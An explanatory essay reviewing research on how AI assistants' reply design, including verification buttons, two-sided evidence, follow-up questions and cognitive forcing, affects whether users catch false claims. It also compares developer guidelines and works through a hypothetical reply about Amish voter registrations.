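Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), varied both how conversational an AI health assistant was and how it prompted people to verify its replies. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test the assistant, which then gave each of them false information. One example, reported by McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The reply came with no option to verify it, a small warning icon, a button that people could click, or a button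 that they had to click to continue.

People believed the assistant more when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a stereotype of machines as mechanical and incapable of judgment, which people applied less to the chatty assistant. A warning icon alone did not make people more doubtful. Nearly half of those who were given a button clicked it, and only those who clicked found the information less credible.

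People who clicked the optional button may already have been suspicious, so the check itself may not explain all of their lower trust. Every answer in the experiment was also false, so a button that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that the standard warning that AI can make mistakes works, because it resembles the icon that had no effect.

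### Evidence for both sides and a second look

An assistant can set out the evidence for and against a claim and let the user decide. Irons and colleagues cite work on claim verification in which such two-sided explanations reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. These explanations suit claims on which the evidence is divided. For a fabricated claim, such as the 180,000 Amish registrations, giving both sides equal space could make it look like an open question. This is an inference from the finding that belief in false headlines rose when GPT-3.5 hedged about them.

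Mike Caulfield, who devised SIFT, recommends following up an AI's answer by asking for the evidence on both sides. *Is the LLM response wrong* (Willison, 2025) describes one of Caulfield's examples, in which Google's AI Mode usually handled a piece of photographic misinformation correctly but sometimes treated it as true. Caulfield then asked what evidence there was for and against the photo being real. The reply began without taking sides and concluded that the photo was fake.

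Caulfield gave NPR a simpler version, which is to ask the chatbot to take a "second whack" at the question by reviewing and summarising the evidence and sources. *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* builds this into a revised routine. The user first pastes in the claim to give the assistant context, then asks for the evidence on each side. Looking into sources is still part of the routine but comes later.

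The order matters because a question asked without context can get an answer that misses the point. Caulfield's example is a post arguing that a bowling company, Bowlero, was destroying the leagues that once held communities together. When he asked about the evidence without first pasting in the post, the answer was more about whether to go bowling there. When he included the post and then asked, he got arguments from both sides. One was that a busy Saturday of casual play can bring in about $60,000, while a league brings in about $50,000 over a whole season. Caulfield points out that the two figures aren't quite comparable and that many of the citations were to Reddit, so the figures are worth tracing to their source before sharing them.

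Caulfield tested follow-up questions while working with Google on a course about AI Mode. He ran more than a thousand trials and scored the answers with an automatic grader he had built. Almost any neutral follow-up improved the answer, and questions about evidence were the most useful for fact-checking. However, he published no figures, and the trials measured the answers, not what users came to believe. The advice to ask such questions is plausible and takes little effort to follow, but no controlled experiment has yet tested it with users.

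Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, gave three language models yes-or-no questions in conversations of different lengths and found that length affected accuracy differently from model to model, so a longer conversation doesn't make every model more accurate. A second answer also isn't an independent check, because it comes from the same model and often draws on the same pages.

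### Asking for the user's judgment first

An assistant can also withhold its verdict until the user has given one. Researchers call this and similar interruptions cognitive forcing. A user who has already written "probably false" will notice if the assistant disagrees, and must then choose between the two views. In other versions, the interruption comes after the assistant's answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people had to answer a question about an AI plan's assumptions, or about what would happen if something changed, before they could proceed.

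*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. Its explanation is that a fluent answer makes people readier to commit to one. This is a good reason to have people record their own view before they see the AI's verdict, because a person who records "not sure" has at least noticed their uncertainty. The experiment did not test that remedy.

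Experiments on cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that, in one-off decisions, cognitive forcing reduces uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations do. In another experiment, presenting an assessment as a question improved discernment more than stating it with reasons. But three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence, particularly among those with a low need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking less.

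If the same holds for checking claims, cognitive forcing would help people who already like to think things through and annoy the rest. But need for cognition isn't the same as verification ability or education, and none of these experiments compared more and less educated users.

### What developers ask of their models

Some AI companies publish guidelines for their models' behavior that address users' independent judgment. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming.

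OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, protects independence mainly by limiting the model's influence. Its 2025 versions forbid the assistant from steering users toward its own agenda. They also rank a confident right answer best, a hedged right answer second, and a confident wrong answer worst. The latest version, as quoted by NPR, tells the assistant to emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support".

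Both documents allow the model to give a short verdict on a false rumour. Anthropic's gives the model more reason to explain how a user could reach the same conclusion. The quoted parts of OpenAI's concern the quality and honesty of the answer, so a model could follow OpenAI's ranking perfectly without ever giving users anything to check.

A developer's written aims for an assistant don't guarantee that it will follow them. Anthropic told NPR that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed or when sources conflict or have a particular viewpoint. In NPR's test, Claude's answers included sources aligned with foreign states more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The experiments on users don't test these documents, because they used fixed answers or instructions that the researchers had written.

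### One claim, two replies

Suppose someone asks whether 180,000 Amish people have newly registered to vote in Lancaster County. A bare verdict would be "No, that's false." A fuller reply could read:

> The claim is false. Lancaster County has about 38,000 Amish residents, more than half under 18, according to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which studies Amish life. A count of at least 180,000 Amish adults in the county would change this answer. You can quickly check this by looking up the county's Amish population.

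Reading it takes about 15 seconds. In a real reply, the second sentence should quote the center, with a link, because a paraphrase can contain the error the user needs to catch.

Both replies are right, but the difference between them would matter if the assistant were wrong. If it had repeated the posts' false claim, a bare "Yes, that's true" would look like any other answer. The fuller reply would have to give a passage and an origin, and some users would notice that the best it could offer was an Instagram post crediting an unnamed preacher, which is weak evidence.

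An assistant could also invent a better source. The quick check would then be the best remaining protection, because it sends the user outside the chat to a number the assistant doesn't control. It works equally well under either verdict, because anyone who looks up the population will find a figure far below 180,000. Searching for the claim itself would be a poor check, because it could lead back to the posts.

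The evidence for each part of the reply varies:

| Part | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Tested | Correct verdicts made beliefs more accurate in several experiments, and wrong ones made them less accurate |
| Decisive passage | Partly tested | People caught more errors with passages than with explanations (Irons and colleagues), but also rejected more right answers |
| Origin | Partly tested | Citations raised trust even when random (Ding and colleagues); their effect on accuracy is less clear |
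| What would change the answer | Inference | Related to two-sided explanations, which reduced overreliance |
| One quick check | Inference | People who clicked to verify false health claims believed them less (Liao and Sundar) |

None of these experiments tested the five parts together. Adding more detail to a reply could also lead people to check less, since they may assume that someone has already done the checking.

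### Who uses the features that take effort

An optional feature will mainly help the people who choose to use it. Suppose an assistant is right on 85 percent of true-or-false claims, and users accept every verdict unless something alerts them to an error. An optional evidence panel lets those who open it catch half of the wrong verdicts, which raises their accuracy by 7.5 points. Sixty percent of stronger checkers open it, but only 20 percent of weaker ones do. A short passage shown to everyone is less thorough and lets users catch a third of the wrong verdicts.

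| Design | Gain for weaker checkers | Gain for stronger checkers | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional panel only | 1.5 points | 4.5 points | +3 points |
| Short passage for everyone | 5 points | 5 points | none |
| Short passage, with the panel behind it | 5.5 points | 6.5 points | +1 point |

In this example, the third design is best for both groups, although it widens the gap slightly. The second design leaves the smallest gap, and the panel alone is the least helpful option for the people who most need help.

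The numbers are invented, and two assumptions favor the short passage. The first is that the passage is as clear to weaker readers as to stronger ones, which would require plain wording and a single number or sentence that settles the question. The second is that it never leads anyone to reject a right verdict. If people rejected 16 percent of right verdicts, as they did with the three passages chosen by word-matching, they would lose more accuracy than they gained, so a passage that doesn't settle the question may be worse than none.

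Caulfield's advice on habits also supports a short default reply. In an interview with Panke, he defended a 30-to-60-second checking routine, comparing it to brushing one's teeth briefly every day instead of thoroughly at weekends. He would reserve it for things that people share or react to strongly. A reply that takes 15 seconds to read leaves time for the check within that limit.

Compulsory checks would also reach people who are weaker at checking, and may be worth the trouble for a question about a drug dose. For everyday claims, they take up every user's time on every answer, including the great majority that are right, and people can switch to another tool. In a pilot by Yazan and colleagues, participants were given a search button that led to a version of DuckDuckGo without AI summaries, but they abandoned it and used Google.

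To test which design is fairer, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a short default, an optional panel or a compulsory check, then compare the gains of more and less educated users. Existing samples are poorly suited to this comparison. Villavicencio and colleagues included only people with at least an undergraduate degree, so their results don't show how an uncertainty display affects people with less education.
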